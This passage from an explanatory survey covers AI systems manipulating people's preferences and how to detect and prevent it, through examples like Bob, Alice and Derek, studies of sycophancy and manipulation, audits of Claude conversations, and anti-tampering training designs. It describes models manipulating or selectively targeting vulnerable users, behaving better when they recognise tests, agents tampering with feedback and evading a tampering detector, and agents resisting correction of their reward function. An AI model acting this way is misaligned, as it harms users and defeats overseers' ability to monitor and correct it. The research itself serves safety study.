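Manipulation increases final reward even sooner than it increases real-time reward. Converting Bob increases real-time reward only over three or more steps, but it increases final reward within one step because the converted Bob scores even the first exposure. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the final-reward objective, because people rate a language model's answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

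ParetoUD, which the researchers propose themselves, takes its name from Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person would score it at least as highly as inaction:

expected total under R_θ with the system ≥ expected total under R_θ with inaction, for every θ

Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably often recommend inaction in practice.

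ParetoUD can also allow influence that makes someone's life worse. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie aims to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than his target. A system can make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. Charlie would prefer drinking two units to one whatever his target was, so ParetoUD allows the system to frighten him. But his own score at each step falls from −1 to −5, mostly because of the anxiety. ParetoUD considers how each version of Charlie would judge the amount he drinks, but not whether any of them would object to how the system changed his target.

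### The poet who gets what he wanted

Initial reward scores a system only by a person's present preferences, but it can still give the system a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life.

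In the example, Derek scores each step at −10 once he is an unhappy poet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ambitious Derek scores each step of writing poetry at 10 and each step without it at 0. If the assistant encourages him for ten steps, and he becomes unhappy after the first,

initial reward = 10 × 10 = 100

real-time reward = 10 − (9 × 10) = −80

Leaving Derek alone would score 0 on both measures. The assistant that maximises initial reward therefore turns him into a poet and keeps him writing, although he is unhappy at every later step. It gains nothing from the change in his values, which is a side effect of giving the earlier Derek what he wanted. Natural-shift reward also favours encouraging him, because it scores outcomes by the values he would have had without the assistant, and he would have remained ambitious.

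The assistant isn't obviously wrong to help Derek. He knew that poetry might not make him happy, and some people willingly give up happiness for their work. But if the assistant keeps pushing him after he wants to stop, it treats his first preference as final.

### Reward lock-in

Optimizing for initial reward can also lead a system to unnaturally keep a person's preferences as they are, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. This can happen to one person, whereas the lock-in that Qiu and colleagues study happens across a population.

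Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when a system learns his preferences. If the system optimizes his initial reward, meaning the preferences he had at the start, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy videos. If he returned to his old self and objected, the system would convert him again. Relearning his preferences from time to time might not help, because the converted Bob would ask for more videos. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned its reward from a patient who endorsed unhealthy thought patterns could keep encouraging them.

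A variant of the cooking game Overcooked shows how a system can actively prevent a change. A robot helps a human player who wants a high score but also enjoys some tasks more than others. Her taste for handling onions, θ, runs from 0 to 1, and the lower it is, the more she enjoys delivering plates. Doing a task makes her like it more:

after an onion: new θ = (1 + θ) / 2

after a plate: new θ = θ / 2

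If she starts at 0, a single onion raises θ to 0.5, and she may then choose to spend more time on onions. A robot with initial reward has a reason to stop her putting that first onion in a pot, even when doing so would help the team's score. A robot with real-time reward instead gains by blocking the plates until she turns to onions. Each dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes onions has more to enjoy.

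### When corruption and improvement look the same

Carroll and colleagues also tell a version of Bob's story in which Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired. But exercise gives her energy, and when she is energetic she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. If the trainer does nothing, she becomes tired again.

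Bob's and Diana's stories have the same states, actions, scores and effects, so a rule that uses only these must treat them alike. The system converts Bob and nudges Diana under real-time reward, and leaves both alone under ParetoUD. A developer who wants the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana could use privileged reward, but would have to decide which version of each person to trust.

Changing the scores doesn't settle the matter. A defender of real-time reward might say the original Bob should score the conversion far below −100 if it is so bad. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

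Diana's case is less clear than it may seem, since she might have a right to be left alone on the couch. A broader objection is that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as whether the videos are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model is incomplete, but doubt that developers could capture everything relevant in the scores they learn from people. The missing facts include some that the philosophical criteria depend on, such as whether the system tricked Bob or whether Diana hired the trainer to push her. Adding them to the model would help, but someone would still have to decide how much each one matters.

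### Looking beyond present preferences

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is based on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He meant it for humanity's shared values, but it can also apply to one person. It gives a reason to trust the original Bob if better information would make him reject the conspiracy theories.

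Nobody can ask this idealised person anything, so a system has to guess what she would want. If it guesses wrong, it might dismiss the real Alice's protests as ignorance. Petersen warns that a system that revises its goals as it learns would also face pressure towards thinkful wishing. Even a correct guess might not protect the person, because serving Derek's ambition changes him even if it is the right one to serve.

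Meta-preferences are preferences about one's own preferences and how they change. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, take their answers into account, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. This would give Charlie a chance to object to being frightened. But a platform that profits from users' time has a reason to ignore their answers, and respecting some meta-preferences may be unethical. A system that can change Alice's preferences might also change her meta-preferences.

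Kanwal and Tran turn meta-preferences into limits on how a system may change people. They propose five: a system should avoid setting a person's short-term wants against her deeper values, act in ways she will endorse later, limit how far and how fast it changes her, avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate, and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. The limit on influence compares her expected preferences with those she would have had under a baseline:

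gap at each step < δ, and Σ_t gap at step t ≤ B

The baseline might be minimal intervention or, for an educational system, a human tutor. This limit would slow the campaign against Alice's worries, but it would also slow a good teacher. The limit on false beliefs could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because the trainer doesn't need to mislead Diana. Later endorsement is weaker protection, because the system has already influenced the person by the time she judges the change. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that choosing the limits requires value judgements. They also warn that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

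*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) proposes aligning AI systems with norms for their social roles instead of with individual preferences. The people affected would negotiate these norms. Roles offer a plausible way to distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Clients hire personal trainers to push them when they are reluctant, but a video service has no similar permission to turn its users into conspiracy theorists. Such norms are harder to settle for a general-purpose assistant, which takes on many roles. If Alice asks for a burger after telling her assistant to refuse, an assistant acting as a good waiter would bring it, while one acting as a good dietitian would remind her of what she said.

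## How manipulation of values can be detected

Even if Alice and her assistant's developers agreed on how it may influence her, the developers would still have to check whether it kept to the agreement. They could examine what the training objective rewards, how Alice changes, how the model behaves in tests, or records of its conversations with many users. Her star ratings wouldn't settle the question, because successful manipulation raises them.

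### What the objective gives a system reason to change

A causal influence diagram can show, before any training, what a system might benefit from influencing. Square decision nodes stand for the system's choices, round chance nodes for other things that can vary (such as Alice's mood), and diamond-shaped utility nodes for what the system tries to maximise. A solid arrow into a chance or utility node shows what can affect it, and a dotted arrow into a decision node shows what the system knows when it chooses.

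According to Everitt and colleagues, a system has a reason to bring about a change if it can cause the change and the change increases its reward. In a causal diagram, effects follow only the arrows, so a system can have a reason to influence a variable X only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility.

In the diagram for Alice's assistant, two paths lead from its reply to its reward:

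reply → dinner → Alice's rating → reward

reply → Alice's concern for her health → Alice's rating → reward

A dotted arrow also runs from Alice's rating to the assistant's next reply, where both paths start again. The developers want the assistant to influence dinner, but Alice's concern for her health also lies on a path, so the assistant may have an incentive to weaken that concern.

In the diagram for single-round RLHF, by contrast, the reward model is already fixed, so the path runs from the reply through the reward model's score to the reward without passing through Alice. This training gives the assistant no reason to change what she cares about, although it can still reward the kind of flattery that earlier raters liked.

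If a piece of information can affect the reward only through the system's later decisions, the system's only reason to influence that information is to make it more informative. Suppose the assistant asks Alice what she wants to eat, cooks it, and earns reward for how well the meal suits her. Her answer affects the reward only through what the assistant cooks, so the assistant gains by asking clearly. If it instead earns reward for matching the meal to her answer, the causal diagram has an arrow directly from the answer to the reward, and the assistant may have a reason to ask when she is hungry and will settle for a burger.

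A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one is present, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. If Alice rated her dinners purely on taste, the path through her concern for her health would still be in the diagram, but easing that concern wouldn't raise her ratings.

A diagram also has to include every arrow to rule out an incentive. If the company later trains a new version on Alice's ratings, that creates a path missing from the single-round diagram. And the diagram covers only incentives created by reward, so it can't rule out manipulative habits that a model picked up from novels.

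### Measuring how a person has changed

To find out whether a system has changed someone's preferences, researchers need to compare them with the inaction baseline, which is how those preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. Researchers can't observe this baseline for someone who has used the system, so they have to estimate it from a model of how people change or from a comparison group.

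In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) use a recommender that offers items at random as a baseline, and call the preference changes that occur under it natural preference shifts. Ideally, they would compare a recommender's users with people who could take in all the available content and choose freely from it, but no such people exist.

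Their method starts from records of the lists that users saw and the items they picked. A neural network estimates a user's next preferences from her history. The method then predicts her next pick from this estimate, assuming that people are more likely to pick items they value more. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the real picks. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers have it offer a list to a simulated user. They draw her pick from the network's prediction, add the list and the pick to her history, and repeat.

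They then value each pick twice:

shift = Σ_t (value of pick t by the preferences she now has − value of pick t by the preferences she would have had)

If a recommender turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he values the videos he picks much more highly than he would have without the recommender's influence. Cookery videos that he would have come to love anyway add nothing to the total difference.

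The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle and started near 130 degrees. Their preferences drifted towards ones they expected the recommender to satisfy. The users also chose less randomly when their preferences lay in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting preferences there, much as Alice's assistant benefits when her dinners become predictable. The researchers trained the network on 7,500 ten-step histories.

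The table shows the average value of a user's picks over the ten steps. The penalised recommenders earned reward equally for all three kinds of value, while the others earned it only for the first.

| Recommender | By her current preferences | By her initial preferences | By her natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
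| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-sighted recommender got the most engagement by gathering its users into one region of the circle. The items those users chose were worse than nothing when judged by the preferences they would have developed naturally. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced the long-sighted recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent. The paper calls that loss slight, though a company might disagree.

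For this table, the researchers used the simulated users' true preferences, which no company has. When they trained and scored the long-sighted recommenders with the network's estimates alone, the penalised one still scored higher. But the network estimated the unpenalised one's total at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised one was close, at 15.15 against a true total of 15.52. The network was therefore least accurate about the recommender that changed its users most, and it made that recommender look safer than it was.

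The method needs a correct model of how people change, which it learns from users of earlier recommenders that may never have done what the new one does. It also needs the right choice rule. The network's estimates stayed fairly accurate when the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong rule, but this test also used simulated users. Carroll and colleagues expect real people to be more complicated, since people's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world. Even with perfect estimates, the measure would flag a recommender that taught its users to love opera, because they wouldn't have come to love it on their own.

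To test whether a system changes what its users want, a company can withhold it from a random group of users and later compare what the two groups want. This randomised holdout does not require a model of how people change. It should begin before people first use the system, because the system's effects may persist after they stop using it, as they did on the social network X.

A holdout measures an average, so large changes in a small share of users are hard to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average shift of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the political effects on X, a company needs roughly 1,600 people in each group at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the system changes only 2 per cent of its users, each by a full standard deviation, the average shift is 0.02 standard deviations and the company needs about 39,000 people in each group.

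Developers can also ask people about a conversation weeks later, when a compliment no longer affects the rating. The delay also separates lasting changes from passing ones. But if the assistant has persuaded Alice completely, she will approve of what it did whenever the developers ask. An outsider who reads the conversation hasn't been flattered or soothed and may notice what she can't, but knows less about what she originally wanted.

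### Testing the model

The simplest tests give a model fixed prompts and count the bad replies. DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests for manipulative design patterns such as sycophancy and tactics for keeping users engaged. The results can depend heavily on how developers set the model up. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 small and medium-sized open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) while they played characters with different personalities. Baseline rates of sycophancy ranged from 12 to 100 per cent. An agreeable character made some models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, much more sycophantic than a disagreeable one did, but had less effect on others. If a company tests a model without a character and then sells it as a warm companion, the results may not show how the model behaves with users.

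Fixed prompts also can't show whether manipulation works, because that depends on how a person responds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to put more money into a risky fund. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

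In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, in 30.3 per cent of its responses when told to manipulate and 8.8 per cent when not. But telling it to manipulate made no significant difference to how often it changed participants' views on policy or their willingness to act on them. Some tactics may have backfired. Participants whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds, while those whose conversations disparaged other people were more likely to. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for multiple comparisons. Even so, counting tactics is a poor way to estimate how much a model influences people.

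The measure of influence has the opposite weakness, because it includes participants who changed their minds after hearing a good argument. The measured influence also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing beliefs less often than the cards did. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

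Another language model acted as the judge and counted the tactics. On clear examples labelled by professors who study manipulation, it was right 94.8 per cent of the time and found 93.8 per cent of the tactics present. On a harder set, drawn from responses flagged by an earlier version of the judge, it matched people's labels only 57.3 per cent of the time. People also disagreed with one another. In a small sample of the hard cases, experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15 and their agreement with ordinary raters was −0.046, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Akbulut and colleagues find it reassuring that the judge was closer to the experts, but 0.15 is very low, which suggests that outside raters will often disagree about subtle cases as well.

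Researchers can also examine what happens inside a model. As a model processes text, it computes numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in these activations associated with a trait or a role. Researchers can find one by comparing the activations when the model displays the trait with those when it does not. In principle, developers could monitor how strongly a model's activations align with the sycophancy vector and get a warning before the model flatters someone.

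*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) adds such directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour rather than to monitor it. Directions for critical roles, such as sceptic and judge, reduced sycophancy 68 per cent as much as a direction made specifically for sycophancy in Gemma, and 98 per cent as much in Qwen. These results show that the role directions affect sycophancy, but not how often a detector based on them would miss flattery or raise a false alarm. The role directions also had little in common with the sycophancy direction. A detector that checks only one direction may therefore miss flattery that arises in another way, although the paper cautions that different directions may share a mechanism.

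A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better in the test. Suppose a model manipulates users in 5 per cent of real conversations, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will manipulate in only 1 per cent of tests. A newer model that recognises 95 per cent of tests will manipulate in 0.25 per cent of them, so it will appear to the developers to be a fourfold improvement even if it manipulates real users just as often.

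Recognising a test could also make a model look worse if it treats an obviously artificial conversation as a story and plays the villain. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones. The researchers attributed this to differences in how the two kinds of participant behave, so an artificial setting can distort results even if the model doesn't recognise it as a test.

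### Reading records of real conversations

Researchers can study how a model behaves outside tests by examining records of ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between people and Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations. A fast model discarded those that were unlikely to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, such as conversations about code. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for their potential to do so. The rates below come from the study and from Anthropic's summary of it.

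| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

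These figures come mostly from conversations about personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

The row on value judgements is the most relevant to value manipulation, but the method is weakest there. The study counted a distortion only if the conversation contained signs that it had happened, such as regret. For example, some users wrote "It wasn't me" after sending messages that Claude had drafted. This method can miss people who don't notice that their values have shifted, as well as people who notice a month later, since they may never tell Claude.

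The rates of severe cases are also less certain than they look. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. By that standard, rating a moderate conversation "severe" counts as agreement. If the model rated one in ten conversations with moderate potential to distort beliefs as severe, these errors would make up more than half of the conversations rated severe.

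In most of these conversations, users asked Claude "what should I do" or "am I wrong" and usually accepted the verdict or script it gave them. This doesn't fit the usual picture of manipulation, and Anthropic describes the users as voluntarily giving up their own judgement, with Claude obliging. But a model can learn to oblige because people reward it, so users' ratings of these conversations matter.

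Researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that a user's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted. It stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, probably because they didn't know they were false. Ratings can therefore help detect manipulation that users come to regret, but users who never notice the manipulation tend to rate the conversation well.

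The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the trend. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any model. One possible explanation is that as models make fewer basic mistakes, people may send less feedback about those mistakes, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the feedback.

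Higher user ratings don't prove that training rewarded this behaviour, since developers rarely train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers therefore tested one of Anthropic's reward models. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the reply that the reward model scored highest. Claude took over the user's judgement in these replies about as often as in replies chosen at random. On these prompts, the reward model neither favoured such replies, as users appeared to, nor discouraged them.

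### When only a few users are affected

The study rated each conversation separately, without linking conversations from the same user. Rated this way, the campaign against Alice's worries might appear as four weeks of mildly soothing replies, none of them rated severe. Anthropic says its safeguards also work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

Auditors could instead read everything that a random sample of users discussed with the model. This runs into trouble if the model treats most people well. The one that Williams and colleagues trained learned to target the 2 per cent of simulated users who rewarded harmful replies. If a deployed model did the same, the chance that a sample of n users would include none of its targets is

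(1 − 0.02)^n

For 100 users, this is 13 per cent. The auditors need 149 users to bring it down to 5 per cent, and 228 to bring it down to 1 per cent.

Reviewers also have to recognise the manipulation when they read it. If 2 per cent of users are targeted and reviewers recognise the manipulation in only half of those cases, the detectable share falls to 1 per cent, and they need to check 299 users to keep the risk of finding nothing to 5 per cent. If they recognise it in one case in ten, they need to check 1,497. A low recognition rate is plausible because a reply that soothes a worried person often looks kind.

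Auditors can improve their chances of detecting manipulation by reading more conversations from the users most likely to be affected. In the Claude study, the potential for distortion was generally higher when users were more vulnerable, more attached to Claude or more dependent on it. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

Auditors can also send the model pairs of messages that differ only in what they reveal about the user, as Williams and colleagues did in one demonstration. If Alice's assistant consistently tells a confident user to see a doctor and a lonely one not to worry, the contrast is suspicious even if each reply seems reasonable alone. But the auditors have to guess which trait affects the model's replies, and a model that detects the test may give both users the same good advice.

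## Learning designs that remove the reason to manipulate

Tests and audits can miss manipulation, especially when it affects few people. Designers can also change what a system earns reward for, so that it gains nothing by manipulating anyone. Researchers have proposed several such designs, many originally meant to address reward tampering, and have tested them mostly in small simulated worlds.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

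A standard agent has a reason to make its later reward functions generous, because it counts the rewards they will give. In current-reward optimisation, the agent instead judges every future state by the reward function it has now. If k is the present step and R_t is the reward function that applies at step t, the two totals are:

standard agent: Σ_t R_t(state at step t)

current-reward agent: Σ_t R_k(state at step t)

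Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. Alice's assistant would keep scoring a week of burgers at 3 points however she later felt about them. The campaign against her worries would then earn 156 points over a year instead of 444, while healthy dinners would still earn 312.

The agent makes a new plan at every step, using its current reward function. If people replace a function that rewards rocks with one that rewards diamonds, the agent may push rocks into the goal area before the change and clear them out afterward. Whether it resists the change depends on how it predicts its own later actions.

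A protective version of the agent correctly predicts that if its reward function changes, it will act on the new one. That would be a loss by its current function, so it has a reason to prevent the change. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the reward function starts out wrong and visiting the user corrects it. This agent avoids the settings, so it doesn't tamper to get more reward, but it also avoids the user, which preserves the designers' mistake, and it collects rocks.

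An accepting version plans as if its present function will guide all its later actions, even though a correction could change that function. The results it predicts are therefore the same with or without a correction, so it has no reason to prevent or cause one. In the grid, it crosses the user's square only because the user is in its way, and after receiving the correction there it switches from collecting rocks to collecting diamonds. If the user had stood in a far corner, it would have kept collecting rocks.

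Both versions need a reward function that affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The rewards must also depend on the state of the world and not on the function's own later settings. The protective version further requires that changes to the function reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change the function to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

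A program on a locked computer may meet these conditions, but a person's preferences don't. What Alice wants affects what she buys, eats and says. An assistant whose present rule rewards healthy eating could gain by making her disgusted by burgers. Judging everything by a person's present preferences also amounts to the initial-reward objective, under which the assistant keeps Derek writing poetry even after he comes to hate it.

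Neither version stops an agent from falsifying the observations that the reward function evaluates, for instance by taping a picture of a diamond over its camera. Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's suggestion to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead. An agent that has taped up the picture still believes that the goal area is empty, so it gains nothing. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, and if the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

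### Learning an intention that the agent cannot change

In direct learning, the agent's score depends on the reward function that people intended, which it never observes. It treats this function as a fixed fact, and treats people's answers, choices and corrections only as evidence about it:

expected score = Σ_R P(R is the intended function | evidence) × R(what happens)

One example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine try to maximize the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine learns about it from the person's actions.

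Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has only one possible reason to influence the evidence, which is to make it more informative. Their result depends on three assumptions:

- The evidence people provide affects the world only through the agent's later actions.
- It tells the agent about the intended reward function but not about how the world works.
- The reward depends on what happens and on the intended function, but not on the evidence.

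In the grid, a direct learner that trusts the user's corrections visits the user as soon as possible. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source, the learner would not change its estimate based on information from that source.

To interpret evidence, the agent needs a model of how people's intentions lead to their answers and actions. The agent never observes the intentions, so it can't learn this model from experience alone, and designers have to supply it. Designers often assume that people usually, but not always, choose what serves their own aims. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't describe evidence the agent has tampered with.

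A made-up example shows what can go wrong. Alice's assistant starts out thinking that she is equally likely to want healthy food or burgers in general. Its designers have told it that she names what she really wants 90 per cent of the time. But at six o'clock she is hungry, and asks for a burger 80 per cent of the time whatever she wants in general. A request for a burger at six is therefore worthless as evidence, yet it raises the assistant's estimate that she wants burgers from 50 to 90 per cent. If the assistant has noticed how often she asks for burgers at six, it can work out its average estimate after asking then:

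0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

The assistant can now steer its own conclusion by choosing when to ask, which makes the process riggable. This happens because it predicts her answers with one model and interprets them with another. If it used the designers' model for both, it would still reach the wrong conclusion, but it wouldn't expect to gain by asking at six.

Even with a correct model, an agent can pursue evidence too aggressively. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more about their preferences. The intended reward function may heavily penalize interrogation, but the agent may not know this while it is still learning the function.

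A direct learner may also disregard a correction that it considers uninformative, which is useful if the person has made a mistake. But if the designers' model is wrong, the learner may disregard a correction that it should have accepted.

### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues explain counterfactual learning with an envelope. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise the reward written in the envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what is already written, so this process is uninfluenceable. If they tell it to maximise the reward that will be written there an hour from now, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the message itself.

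The designers can fix the second instruction by changing it to refer to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing by doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

The same repair works for any learning process. Designers choose a default policy, such as going straight to the mother in the career example. For each possible environment μ, they consider the histories h that this policy would produce and apply the original learning rule to them:

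P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | default policy, μ) × P(R | h)

The agent's actual actions and observations now matter only as evidence about which environment it is in. Suppose the default for Alice's assistant is to ask her one open question at noon and do nothing else. The assistant thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she would have answered by asking for healthy food. If she requests a burger at six, and would have done so whatever her answer at noon, the estimate stays at 70 per cent.

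Designers no longer have to specify how Alice's answers reflect her deeper wishes, because the target is the answer she would have given. The agent can learn to predict this answer if the causes of her answers work the same way in the real world and the imagined one. The agent may still have a reason to seek information about that answer by unwelcome means. Everitt and colleagues also warn that both direct and counterfactual learning can require a lot of computation.

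Someone also has to choose the default policy, and a poor choice will produce poor evidence. If the default were to ask Alice at six, when she was hungry, the assistant would pursue what she would have said then.

The agent may also ignore real corrections that people would not have made under the default policy, so the design is weakest when people need to correct something the agent itself has done. Suppose Alice notices her assistant soothing her and tells it to stop. Under the default, it would never have soothed her, so she would never have complained. Her complaint therefore doesn't change what the assistant is trying to achieve, except as evidence of what she would have said at noon.

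### Leaving changes in the person out of the score

An assistant could also earn reward for the dinners it serves but not for any change it causes in Alice's attitude to them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward function for and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A path-specific objective counts an action's effects on the reward only if they don't pass through the delicate part:

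score of an action = reward if the action changed everything else, but the delicate part developed as it would have under a default action

A soothing reply would then earn only as much reward as the resulting dinner would be worth to Alice if she still worried about her health. Designers can estimate how her concern would have developed by simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how such concerns usually change, or assuming that her concern stays the same. These estimates must not depend on what the assistant does.

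Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. A standard agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as though the person will stay on the path, so it takes the long way.

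If the person falls in for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases because the agent adapts to changes without trying to cause them. When they gave the agent a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the empty path. With a penalty of 11 points for pushing, it averaged 0.9 points, compared with −1 for the standard agent.

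The design is safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do much harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this "stability" and compare it to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already encounter influences from many directions, but don't claim to have proved it.

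They tested the objective in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the change in users' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. But users' interests still changed, as they did even with random recommendations. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, which changes their interests faster even if it has no incentive to change them.

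The score is also difficult to calculate outside a simulation. Beyond a single step, designers can't determine from experiments alone how much of an action's effect passes through the delicate part, so they need further assumptions about cause and effect. They must also decide which parts are delicate. If they include all of Alice's tastes, the assistant loses its reason both to soothe away her worries and to teach her to enjoy lentils.

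### Rating one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a design for agents that can interfere with any feedback they receive. A supervisor rates how good an action would be, including its long-term consequences. The agent's policy picks two actions independently. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Training uses that rating only to make the rated action more or less likely.

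Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supervisor gives honest work 1 point and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 points to the next rating. The agent chooses each option half the time.

| | Rating for work | Rating for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks about the action it takes | 1 | 10 |
| The agent asks about an independently chosen action | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

In the second row, tampering raises both average ratings by 5 points, so work keeps its 1-point lead even if the supervisor doesn't detect the tampering.

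Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D simulation where agents collected apples. The simulation stored each piece of feedback as the distance between two movable blocks, so an agent could change its feedback by moving the blocks. The table shows results for one task.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
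| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with feedback the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent rate is a rough measure of accidental interference. Decoupled approval matched this rate. The agent trained with the detector learned to avoid detection by moving each block a little at a time.

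Approval without decoupling accounts for most of the improvement. Agents in both approval conditions optimised only the next rating, so they had no reason to look for blocks to move. Without decoupling, they still tampered when they came across the blocks while collecting apples. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards rather than from human supervisors, so the experiment doesn't show how well people could provide it.

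The mathematical guarantee holds only if tampering changes the ratings of all actions equally. A compliment that puts Alice in a generous mood might come close to this. Persuading her that burgers are healthy doesn't, because it raises her approval of burgers in particular. If tampering in the example above added 10 points only to ratings of tampering, then even with decoupling, tampering would get an average rating of 5 and honest work would get 1. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing, and acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. Decoupled approval therefore protects better against inflated scores than against changes in what people value.

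People may also find it harder to rate an action the agent doesn't take. When her assistant asks about a dinner other than tonight's, Alice has to imagine it rather than taste it.

### Approving each step without waiting for the result

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address strategies in which one action prepares for a reward later on. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent's optimisation horizon is a single step, but its reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be in the future:

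score of an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval of its future usefulness

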